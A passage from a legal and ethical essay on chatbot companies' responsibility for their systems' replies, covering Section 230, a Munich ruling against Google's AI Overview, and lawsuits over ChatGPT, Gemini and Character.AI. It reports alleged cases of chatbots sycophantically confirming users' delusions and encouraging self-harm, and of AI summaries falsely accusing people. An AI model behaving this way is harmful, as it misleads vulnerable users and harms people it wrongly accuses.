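When asked directly, people don't seem to find chatbots very authoritative. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search on average. Anderl's participants rated encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source in general, even though they had found particular answers more credible when they came from a chatbot or a voice. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) found that people rated human and AI-generated text as similarly credible, whichever interface displayed it.

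The label "AI" can also make people think less of a text. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a study in which people who didn't know the source found AI-written answers about mental health more authentic, professional and practical than human ones. The answers seemed less authentic when people were told that AI had written them.

Yet about a tenth of the world's adults used ChatGPT at least once a week, and about a quarter of their queries were requests for information, according to a 2025 estimate that Yazan and colleagues cite. The flood experiment found the same split within one group of people. Participants who described themselves as more familiar with AI rated the assistant as less competent but were more likely to follow it.

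People can rely on a chatbot they don't trust much, because trust is a matter of degree, while a decision often isn't. Suppose a woman thinks a chatbot has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a quiz question and her own guess has a 35 per cent chance. She might truthfully tell a pollster that she doesn't trust it much, but she should still choose its answer on every such question. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers's team, people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, and the model's answer was right in 39 per cent of those same cases. Following the model was therefore reasonable, even though people couldn't tell when it was wrong.

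People may also be thinking of different things when they answer. They may remember stories about ChatGPT's blunders when asked about it in general, but they judge the text itself when asked about a clear paragraph on appendicitis.

Low trust protects people less when a chatbot keeps agreeing with them. Suppose the man who went from 10 to 78 per cent after five agreeing replies had been much more sceptical, and each reply had multiplied his odds by only 1.2. One reply would have raised his estimate to 12 per cent, but ten would have raised it to 41 per cent, and he could still have said throughout that he didn't fully trust the chatbot.

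### From seeming authoritative to owing something

Listeners can overrate a speaker who has done nothing wrong. Suppose the guests at a party believe whatever a man with a deep, calm voice tells them about wine. He owes them nothing just because he has that voice. It would be different if he had put it on to impress them, was selling the wine, or knew that one of them was about to spend her savings on his tip.

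The argument that a chatbot company owes its users something therefore needs three steps:

1. Users give the chatbot's replies more weight than they deserve.
2. The company causes this, profits from it or can foresee that people will rely on the replies.
3. A company in that position should take reasonable steps to reduce the misplaced reliance.

The evidence for the second step is strongest on whether companies can foresee the problem. Any company can now read research showing that people rarely check links and can hardly tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and it can repeat these tests on its own chatbot. The evidence that companies cause the problem is stronger for some features than for others. Companies largely control the length of answers, the links in them and how certain they sound, all of which changed how much people believed. Warmth made a difference in the quiz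 but not in decisions about the flood barrier, and the test of tailoring provides little evidence that memory is a cause.

Profit by itself is the weakest ground for holding a company responsible. None of these researchers measured whether seeming authoritative earns a company money, though it plausibly brings users back. A grocer also profits when his customers wrongly believe that honey cures colds. We would hardly blame him if he had never heard of the belief, but once he knows about it, he shouldn't encourage it.

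The company's responsibility to users depends on the gap between how reliable its chatbot seems and how reliable it is. An encyclopedia's publisher also creates, foresees and profits from readers' trust, but it has little extra responsibility to them if its articles deserve that trust. A chatbot company can narrow the gap by making the answers better or by making them sound less certain. It could only have made its answer to the man's question sound less certain, because even a better model could not have seen inside the van.

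Someone watching a feed can usually see who made each item. If a clip about hidden cameras comes from a shop that sells camera detectors, the man can take that into account. The chatbot's reply has no author to look up, so he has to judge it by its fluency, confidence and links. Seeing a name doesn't always help, since the username in the Polish experiment may be why the false claims were more credible. But a person who poses as a doctor on a forum is responsible for doing so, and the site at most shares the blame. The chat involves no such person, and the company shaped nearly everything that made the reply seem authoritative.

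The argument would fail at its first step if users relied on chatbots about as much as the quality of the replies justified. Researchers could test this by letting people ask a chatbot about matters that concern them and recording whether they acted on good replies much more often than on bad ones. Low trust ratings in a survey wouldn't be enough to show this, because people who give low ratings may still follow the advice.

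Steyvers's team didn't ask anyone to judge the same explanations in a textbook, where people might have been just as bad at spotting the errors. If readers overrate confident books as much as confident chatbots, the company still has a duty to its users, but a publisher whose book sounds more certain than its evidence allows owes readers the same care.

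## Whose words a court takes the answer to be

Suppose the book on surveillance had falsely named a real family as spies. The family could sue for defamation, harming someone's reputation with a false statement, but the law would treat the author, the publisher and the bookshop differently. The author would be liable as the speaker. Traditionally, her publisher would be liable too, even if it had no idea that the claim was false. A bookshop, which lawyers call a distributor, would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the book was defamatory.

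Internet companies would rather be treated like bookshops, which sell other people's words. Courts have therefore had to decide whose words a user is reading when software picks a post or writes an answer. A ruling that the words are the company's own would support the idea that chatbots produce proxy speech.

### How Section 230 moved the line

In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.*, Judge Matey, writing separately from Shwartz (2024), traces the distinction back to the telegraph. An operator who passed on the message "John is a crook" usually couldn't tell whether it was true. American courts rarely held the telegraph company responsible unless it knew a message was harmful.

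Two New York courts applied the same distinction to online services. In 1991, one compared CompuServe, which didn't review its users' posts, to a library. CompuServe won because it hadn't known about the post in question. In 1995, the other treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened messages to keep its service suitable for families. A company that tried to remove offensive posts could therefore be liable for any it missed, which made it safer not to review posts at all.

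Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another "information content provider" supplied. The law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so it does not protect a company for content the company helped create.

In 1997, a federal appeals court decided in *Zeran v. America Online* that Section 230 also rules out liability as a distributor, and most other courts followed. An online service therefore has more protection than a bookshop, because it can avoid liability even after it learns that a post is defamatory. Matey thinks *Zeran* was a mistake. He reads Section 230 as protecting services only for hosting other people's posts and leaving the duties of distributors in place.

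### Two rulings on feeds

In *Force v. Facebook, Inc* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel, or their families, sued Facebook, alleging that its algorithms had put posts encouraging such attacks into the attackers' news feeds. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that Section 230 protected Facebook. The majority reasoned that publishers have always matched content with readers, and that Facebook was doing the same job unusually well. It pointed out that putting a post on a homepage recommends it more than putting it elsewhere, and that websites have long chosen what to show people by their location and language. According to Proskauer's *Facebook Shielded by CDA Immunity Against Federal Claims* (2019), the majority also found that Facebook hadn't helped to develop the posts, because other people had supplied their essential content.

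Katzmann (2019), one of the three judges in *Force v. Facebook, Inc*, disagreed. He imagines an acquaintance who phones an author, says he has read everything she has published, and suggests another writer she would get on with. The caller is giving her his own message, even though he did not write the other writer's books. Courthouse News' *Facebook Not Liable for Connecting Terrorists Among Users* quotes Katzmann's view that Facebook likewise tells "you, specifically" what it thinks you will like.

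Five years later, an appeals court in Philadelphia came close to this view. TikTok's For You Page had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a "Blackout Challenge" video, which urged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died, and her mother sued. Shwartz, writing for the court, relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided a few weeks earlier. The justices had found that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own editorial judgement, so the First Amendment protects the feed. Shwartz concluded that TikTok's recommendations must then also be its own speech under Section 230, which shields platforms only from liability for what other people provide.

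The digital rights group EFF objects that a company can have both protections, and this objection seems strong. A newspaper editor expresses a judgement by choosing which readers' letters to print, but the words are still the readers'. Congress also passed Section 230 partly so that companies like Prodigy could make such choices without becoming liable for everything they left up. Shwartz's ruling also may not apply to every feed. The Supreme Court left aside algorithms that respond only to what users do, and TikTok conceded that the complaint didn't describe such an algorithm.

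Even if the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, it conveyed only that the video would interest Nylah, not that the challenge was safe. If a court attributed a similar message to the video site the man used, it still wouldn't be attributing to the site any claim about his neighbours.

Matey reached a similar result without relying on whether TikTok had spoken. According to the complaint, TikTok kept recommending the challenge videos even though it knew that children had died attempting the challenge and that its algorithm was sending the videos to children. Matey thought this knowledge was enough to let the mother sue over the recommendations. His reasoning is close to the control view, while Shwartz's is closer to the speaker view.

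The Supreme Court hasn't settled the disagreement between the appeals courts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) discusses *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) alongside the Section 230 cases, but the Court decided *Taamneh* without applying Section 230. The justices unanimously rejected a claim against Twitter over an attack by Islamic State, whose posts Twitter's algorithm had recommended, because they found that Twitter hadn't aided and abetted the attack.

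Some plaintiffs avoid the question of speech by suing over design. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the state may sue Instagram's owner over features that allegedly addict young people, because the alleged harm comes from how the app works rather than from what anyone posted.

A chatbot's reply fits Section 230 less well than a feed does. The man provided the details about the curtain and the van, but the chatbot itself generated the statement that his suspicion made sense. Courts have hardly begun to rule on such cases. Crowell & Moring describes two in California, *Forrest* and *Bouck*, about Meta's use of AI to enhance or revise advertisements. The court treated it as a question of fact whether Meta had contributed enough to the content to lose its protection. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan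 Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), courts are becoming more reluctant to dismiss such claims before hearing evidence.

### The search that got a "Yes"

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, dealt with a system that answers people, Google's "AI Overview". A language model writes these summaries, which appear above some search results with links to web pages. In January 2026, somebody searched for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's shop, together with "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam. The overview began with "Yes" and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. The text also included a list of the alleged scam's features and advice not to pay unjustified demands. Another search six days later produced a different overview, which also began with "Yes".

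The model had mixed the publisher up with other firms. The first page it linked to was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. The publisher and a related company asked the court to stop Google from repeating the claims, and the court granted most of their request on 28 May. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order.

People who search for a company's name and "scam" may be worried, or may only want to check a rumour. The overview confirmed the premise of the search, much as the chatbot confirmed the man's suspicion. But the premise may not have been the searcher's own. Google didn't dispute that its autocomplete function offered the word "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") when someone typed the publisher's name. Its software could therefore suggest a suspicion and then confirm it, which is a problem for the view that users are responsible for the premises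 they supply.

### Three grounds for calling it Google's own content

German law distinguishes between direct interferers, who infringe somebody's rights by their own conduct, and indirect interferers, who contribute to an infringement by someone else. Courts have usually treated search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation to them. The Munich court treated Google as a direct interferer, and the trade news site PPC Land divides the court's reasons into three.

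The overview had its own wording and structure. Its headings and advice didn't come from the linked pages, and the court thought the opening "Yes" already went beyond presenting links. Since Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms, the court held that Google was responsible for the results.

The court gave most weight to claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the publisher's supposed connection with the other firms, because Google couldn't have been passing those on from someone else.

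The last reason was that the publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, because they hadn't made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for a falsehood that takes some work to uncover. This is a good reason to make Google liable, but it isn't evidence that Google was speaking, because the same reason could justify making a factory clean up a river when nobody else can.

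The first two of these reasons make the reply to the man even easier to attribute to a company than the overview was. The reply was not based on linked pages, so the company could not point to another author.

Shwartz noted that if Nylah had found the video by searching for it, TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's content. In Munich, somebody did search, but the court still treated the result as Google's own. The rulings are compatible, because a search that returns someone else's video only passes on that person's words, whereas Google's overview added new ones.

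In an earlier copyright case, LG München I (2025) held that control over a language model's output, and with it responsibility, can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not if the prompt is simple. By analogy, the man's plain account of the curtain and the van would leave control with the company. Control might pass to a user who reworded the question until the chatbot agreed.

### Why the rules for search engines didn't apply

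Google relied on two decisions by Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018, that court declined to make search engines check pages in advance, because nobody could find their way around the internet without search engines and an operator usually has no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich court answered that people can manage without an overview, since the links already let them find things. It added that Google can check an overview by comparing it with the pages behind it, without contacting anyone.

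The other decision, from 2013, concerned autocomplete. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google was responsible in principle for the words it suggested, but had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich court thought an overview went well beyond autocomplete, because it gives people an answer rather than only suggesting what to ask.

The Munich court did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains, because the publisher had complained. The publisher's lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the publisher used the online form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. In the meantime, a search had produced a similar overview.

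Google also argued that sensible users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if others could discover that it is false. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, because many people read only the front page. The overview made sense on its own and contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to look further. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The court's view of how readers behave fits the experiment by Ding's team, in which people checked only about a tenth of the answers that had links.

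Parts of the overview were opinions, which German law protects even when they are unfounded. The Munich court gave Google's opinions less weight than a person's, partly because they came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction. People who think a chatbot says nothing use a similar observation to argue that there is no speaker to hold responsible, but the court counted it against Google.

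### What the publisher failed to stop

The publisher lost on two points. It objected to the claim that it worked with a debt collection agency, but the court thought the claim did too little damage for Google to have to prove it, and the publisher hadn't shown it was false.

The publisher also wanted to stop Google from stating that it sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The court found no such statement in either overview and thought readers had at most inferred it. This is a little odd, because the first overview ends with a warning about a known scheme involving exactly these practices. Perhaps the court took the warning to be about the scheme rather than the publisher.

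The rule behind this finding matters more for belief reinforcement. A German court can prohibit an implied claim if it is factual and readers can't avoid inferring it. If the chatbot tells the man how far the camera in the van can see, a court might still decide that he inferred the camera's existence himself. Much of the reinforcement in a conversation works through this kind of implication.

The order also didn't depend on fault, so the court didn't have to find that anyone at Google had been careless. It awarded no damages. This kind of responsibility is closest to answerability, since Google had to stop standing by what its system had stated.

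### Other German courts and the appeal

The Munich order is preliminary, and Xpert.Digital quotes a response to it that announces plans to appeal. Other German courts have reached similar conclusions by different routes. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists three:

- In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview under competition law. It dismissed the case because, according to PPC Land, the overview turned out not to be false.
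- Later that month, a Hamburg court applied the law of personality rights to something that a chatbot had made up.
- In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Vetrugno thinks the courts are converging, but a Berlin court ruled differently four days after the Munich ruling. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports that the Berlin court rejected trademark and competition claims over AI search summaries. The court reasoned that users understand these as summaries of other people's websites, and that the operator only provides the technical framework. Grünecker prefers this approach. But the court was deciding whether the summaries were the operator's own commercial communication, which is a narrower question than whether the operator is liable for a false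 accusation. Its reasoning is also hard to apply when a summary includes a claim that appears on none of the websites.

### Two American defamation cases

In the US, OpenAI won the first such case to reach a reasoned decision. The journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him without a trial.

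According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the judge, Tracie Cason, gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that the summary hadn't harmed him. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports the third reason, that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings and contradicted itself, and Riehl had established within 90 minutes that the claim was false. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters failed to show that Riehl had ever believed the claim.

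The ruling protects OpenAI less than it might seem to, because Cason considered the reader's position. Riehl was a sceptical journalist who could look up the lawsuit. The man had no document to check, and the reply to him contained no contradictions. But the test concerns a reasonable reader, so a court might ignore his fear and his lack of sleep.

Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, let a similar claim go ahead in Delaware. The activist Robby Starbuck complains of 22 statements that Google's AI produced between August and October 2025, including false accusations of rape and false claims that he has a criminal record. According to Starbuck, the AI also stated that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him and that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him. Google objected that he can't call the AI unreliable and then rely on its output about user numbers and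 bias. The objection is a good one, but at this stage Adams had to draw every reasonable inference in Starbuck's favour, and she found it at least possible that this output was true.

We can therefore infer little from the ruling about who will win or whose words they were. For this motion, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on that. Google also didn't invoke Section 230 in seeking dismissal. Adams treated the Walters case as different mainly because Cason had seen evidence of what warnings the reader got, while Adams had no such evidence.

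Because Starbuck is a public figure, American law will require him to prove that particular people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Nobody at Google wrote the 22 statements, which looks like the gap that Löhr describes. Starbuck's lawyers hope to fill it with letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the statements. If the people in charge of the AI's output knew about the problem and did nothing, Google could be liable.

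### The neighbours' claim and the man's

The publisher, Walters and Starbuck all sued over false statements about themselves. None of them claimed that the AI had misled them. If the man's neighbours are innocent, their position is closer to the plaintiffs' than his is, because the chatbot told him that it made sense to suspect them. A court could still rule against them if it decided that "Your suspicion makes sense" is an opinion about his reasoning rather than a statement of fact about them.

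In a defamation case, the man would be only the audience. His growing confidence would help show how the reply had harmed his neighbours, but defamation law protects reputations, and nobody had damaged his. A chatbot may also reinforce a belief just as strongly without accusing anybody, as when it assures someone that he has made a great scientific discovery.

A court could therefore rule that the reply was the company's own speech and still give the man nothing. To recover his own losses, he would also have to show that the company owed a duty to him as the listener.

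## What a speaker owes a listener in law

American law deals with most careless harm through negligence. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused a loss. Judges usually decide whether there was a duty, often before hearing any evidence. If there was no duty, the claim fails however careless the defendant was. Doctors, lawyers and others who advise one person at a time owe that person a duty, but people who write for the public rarely owe one to each reader.

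### The mushroom guide

In 1988, two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, then cooked and ate them and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, Putnam, alleging that the guide described the deadliest species wrongly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

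The two readers had relied partly on strict product liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect however careful it was. The court limited this rule to tangible things. It accepted that a chart for pilots can be a product, because pilots use it much as they use a compass, but it compared the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It worried that authors would stop writing about subjects such as cutting trees and keeping bees if they risked having to pay for any mistake.

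The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check what its authors write. Putnam didn't have to print a warning either, since it couldn't have known what to warn about without checking the book. The Ninth Circuit applied the same rule in *Sinai v. Mitchell Books* to reject a claim by a reader of car repair books.

Speaking to the public can still create a duty. *Winter* mentions a Californian radio station that encouraged teenagers to race each other to wherever its disc jockey was. The station was liable when two of them caused a fatal crash. *Good Housekeeping* could be held liable for a defective product because the magazine had itself examined the product and given it a seal of approval.

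A chatbot company can compare itself to Putnam, since none of its employees checked the sentence about the man's suspicion. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the guide, and readers could have tried suing its two authors, whereas the man has no separate author to sue. The court also suggested that software might resemble a compass if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce, but that description fits a faulty route planner better than a chatbot's opinion of the neighbours.

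### The newsletter and the client

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, revoked Lowe's registration as an investment adviser and then tried to stop him from publishing investment newsletters. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). It held that the law on investment advisers covers people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", whether in speech or in writing. Lowe offered the same commentary to everyone. The justices thought the law was meant to address dangers of fraud and deception that arose in personal dealings, not in publications that anyone could buy.

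Justice White agreed with the result but based it on the First Amendment. He reasoned that people practise a profession when they personally handle a client's affairs and claim to exercise judgement for that client based on the client's circumstances. A government may require a licence for such work. When a speaker has no such relationship with a particular person, a licensing rule restricts speech and must meet a much stricter test.

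An adviser, unlike a newsletter's author, can ask about a client's debts before recommending a share. A client who is paying for the adviser's judgement also has little reason to check it, whereas a newsletter's readers know that the author has never heard of them. The number of possible claims matters too, because an adviser who is careless with one client risks one lawsuit, while a careless sentence in a book could bring one from every reader. Publishers might respond to that risk by avoiding useful subjects.

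Unlike Lowe's newsletter, the reply "Your suspicion makes sense" reads as a judgement about the circumstances the man had described. Under *Lowe*, it makes no difference that he got it in writing. But he hadn't engaged anyone to manage his affairs, and a friend who makes the same remark isn't practising a profession. Fitting the words to one person is therefore only part of what makes someone a professional adviser. *Lowe* also concerned whom a government may require to register, not who is liable for bad advice.

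### A book, a stranger or an adviser

The law professor Jane Bambauer examined how these rules might apply to AI in her 2023 article *Negligent AI Speech*. In the introduction, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, she notes that a few wealthy companies now produce much of the careless speech that used to come from billions of internet users. She concentrates on duty because a claim fails early if the defendant owed none, even if the injured person could prove everything else.

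According to Margot Kaminski's 2024 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Bambauer thinks a developer's liability depends a lot on what a court compares the AI system to. If its output is like a book, the developer won't and shouldn't be liable, as in *Winter*. If it is more like professional legal or medical advice, the developer might owe a higher duty of care. A stranger falls between the two and usually owes a listener very little.

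*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) illustrates the stranger's legal position with a 1959 Pennsylvania case. A coal operator taunted a business visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. The court held that the operator wasn't liable for the taunts, because an adult with all his mental faculties can decide whether to listen. Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, thinks that most uses of chatbots resemble reading a book or talking to a stranger, and that developers shouldn't usually be liable for either kind of use.

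A general chatbot can move along Bambauer's scale within one conversation. When the man asks how small a camera can be, the answer resembles a page of the surveillance book. When he describes the curtain and the van, the chatbot is more like a stranger who has listened to his story. That comparison is too favorable to the company, though, because the company, unlike a stranger, has measured how often its chatbot agrees with people who are wrong. The Pennsylvania court's reasoning also depends on the listener being able to weigh what he hears, and a user in the middle of a delusion may not be able to.

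A companion chatbot is harder to classify. Its company invites users to treat it as a friend, and friends usually have no legal duty to give each other careful advice, though they may owe each other more morally than strangers do. A court that treated the chatbot as a real friend could therefore decide that the company isn't liable. The better argument for a duty is that the company encourages users to trust and depend on the chatbot. Tone accepts that a duty can arise when a trusted speaker has a special relationship with a listener, even if the speaker isn't a professional.

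An assistant sold for medical questions comes closest to a professional adviser, especially if it asks about symptoms before recommending treatment. A general chatbot may do the same, though it wasn't sold for that purpose. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. His position was close to a patient's if a court considers how ChatGPT answered him, but closer to a reader's if it considers what OpenAI sold him.

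Bambauer also suggests comparing AI systems to precocious children who wander about, though she admits the analogy is strained. Parents can be liable for poor supervision even though they didn't choose what the child did. Under this analogy, courts would ask what a company had done to find and reduce recurring harms. It suits sycophancy better than the other comparisons do because sycophancy is a recurring fault.

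She concludes that existing duties could be too broad, too narrow or both. A company that knew its chatbot agreed with nearly everyone could escape liability if a court compared the chatbot to a book. If the court compared it to an adviser, the company could be liable for a single careless remark about a van. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) find many obstacles to holding anyone liable for what models generate. They oppose both general immunity and broad liability, and want courts to look at how developers built the particular system.

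### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Air Canada lost a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, over what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Another page of the website stated the opposite, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

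Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

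In the tribunal's view, it made no difference whether Moffatt got the information from a static page or a chatbot. The ruling therefore supports holding Air Canada responsible, but not the idea that a chatbot's reply carries a duty that fixed text lacks.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and its facts were unusually favourable to the customer. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question about Air Canada's own fares, on which the airline was the obvious authority, and Moffatt lost a definite sum by relying on the answer. The company behind the man's chatbot has no special knowledge of his neighbours and makes no rules about them, so *Moffatt* helps him much less than it would if the chatbot had misinformed him about the price of his subscription.

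### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025, in an early ruling on companion chatbots, a federal court in Florida allowed most of her case to go ahead. At that stage the court had to assume her allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the chatbot had caused his death.

According to National Law Review, the court let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech but wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. This left the question open for the company to raise again later. In July 2025 the court refused to let the company appeal that question early.

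Character Technologies had also argued that product liability law didn't apply because it provided a service. The court treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims because she complained about specific design features. That ruling can be reconciled with *Winter* because the mushroom hunters complained only about what the book told them, whereas a complaint about how an app checks its users' ages would stand even if every reply were harmless. A complaint that a chatbot told a boy the wrong things is much closer to *Winter*.

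In January 2026, Garcia and other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant with ties to the company, on undisclosed terms. A settlement isn't an admission of fault, and because of this one, no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

### What the ChatGPT cases have decided so far

In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including claims that ChatGPT's sycophantic design had reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. Coordination lets the court handle similar cases together and is not a ruling on whether the claims are true. The proceeding is called the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service".

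According to National Law Review, it may be hard to prove that ChatGPT has a defective design, because no engineer writes a particular reply and so the faulty part or a safer alternative may be hard to identify. This is less of a problem for sycophancy, because OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in 2025, which suggests that a safer alternative was available.

Four more families or individuals sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes Charbel Habib from Lebanon, whose son Mathias died at 15. Habib believes ChatGPT persuaded Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. In three sessions, he counted 32 mentions of "flourishing" and its Greek equivalent, "eudaimonia". The count shows that the idea came up repeatedly, but not who raised it or whether it contributed to Mathias's death. On 1 December 2026, KQED described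 the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

Emily Lyons, who administers the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, brought the suit closest to the man's case. Soelberg killed his mother and himself. Lyons alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT assured him that he wasn't crazy and convinced him that his mother was spying on him and trying to kill him. His mother's estate is suing separately in a state court.

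OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because the two cases were so similar. He refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His ruling was procedural and didn't decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death. But he pointed out that a chatbot might encourage delusions in a way that led to one death and not the other, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other. So the son's estate might lose even if the mother's won.

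The man's claim and his neighbour's would be separate in the same way. Hers would depend on whether the company could foresee that a user might damage someone's property, while his would depend on what the company owed a user who trusted the reply. He would also have to explain why he should recover anything for a window he chose to smash.

State governments have sued on grounds that don't require a duty to any particular listener. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day as the four new San Francisco plaintiffs, and Florida's had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't. The eight also allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as generally trustworthy, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to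 keep them coming back. If they can prove this, it won't matter whether ChatGPT asserts anything, because the false assertions were in OpenAI's own advertising. But such a case wouldn't address what the chatbot told an individual user about his family.

### Knowing that a particular user is dangerous

A therapist can owe a legal duty to someone who is not their patient. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his clinicians that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They alerted the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her. He then killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person.

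In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) proposes a similar but narrow duty for AI companies. If a company's systems flagged a user as dangerous, the company might have to restrict the account or alert the police or an emergency contact. Lior would consider extending the duty to users who might harm themselves. Twenty-nine American states already require therapists to warn or protect people, and another 17 allow them to.

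Lior discusses the case of Jonathan Gavalas, whose father is suing Google over his suicide. The father alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, encouraged his son to die so that he and the chatbot could be together. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. If this is true, Google had a warning about a specific user, which Putnam never had about its readers.

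A lawsuit by a woman suing as Jane Doe fits *Tarasoff* even better, because she identified herself to the company. Her complaint, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, alleges that ChatGPT convinced her former boyfriend that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. When others urged him to get help, ChatGPT rated him "level 10 in sanity". OpenAI's automated system closed his account over suspected weapons activity, but an employee restored it the next day. Doe says she later told OpenAI that he was stalking her, and that the company promised to act but did nothing.

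One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which can make a person liable for lending a car to someone they know is drunk. This claim is promising because it concerns giving him access and doesn't depend on any particular reply. Eugene Volokh still doubts that most of her claims will succeed. She mainly alleges emotional distress, and negligence law rarely compensates people for that without a physical injury. Courts have also usually held that the First Amendment bars negligence claims over the content of speech. He thinks a defamation claim might do better, since ChatGPT helped produce reports that described her as abusive and dangerous.

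There are good reasons to keep any such duty narrow. One is the risk of false alarms, which the Tumbler Ridge case raised. Lior also points out that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence and that there is often no identifiable victim to warn. Companies might also stop looking for danger to avoid acquiring a duty, though Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse. OpenAI denies that it had any duty to warn in the Florida State University case, according to Law360.

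Lior's argument is weakest on privacy. Lior thinks a duty to warn could be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because companies owe users less confidentiality. But people tell chatbots many of the things they would tell a therapist, and disclosure can harm them just as much even when the law doesn't protect what they said.

*Tarasoff* wouldn't have helped the man or his neighbour on the facts so far, because the man wrote about a curtain and a van and never threatened anyone. The duty depends on what a company learns about a user and who is in danger, so it could also apply to a video site that received a threat in a comment. The duty doesn't make agreeing with a false belief wrong in itself.

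### What the trials over feeds decided

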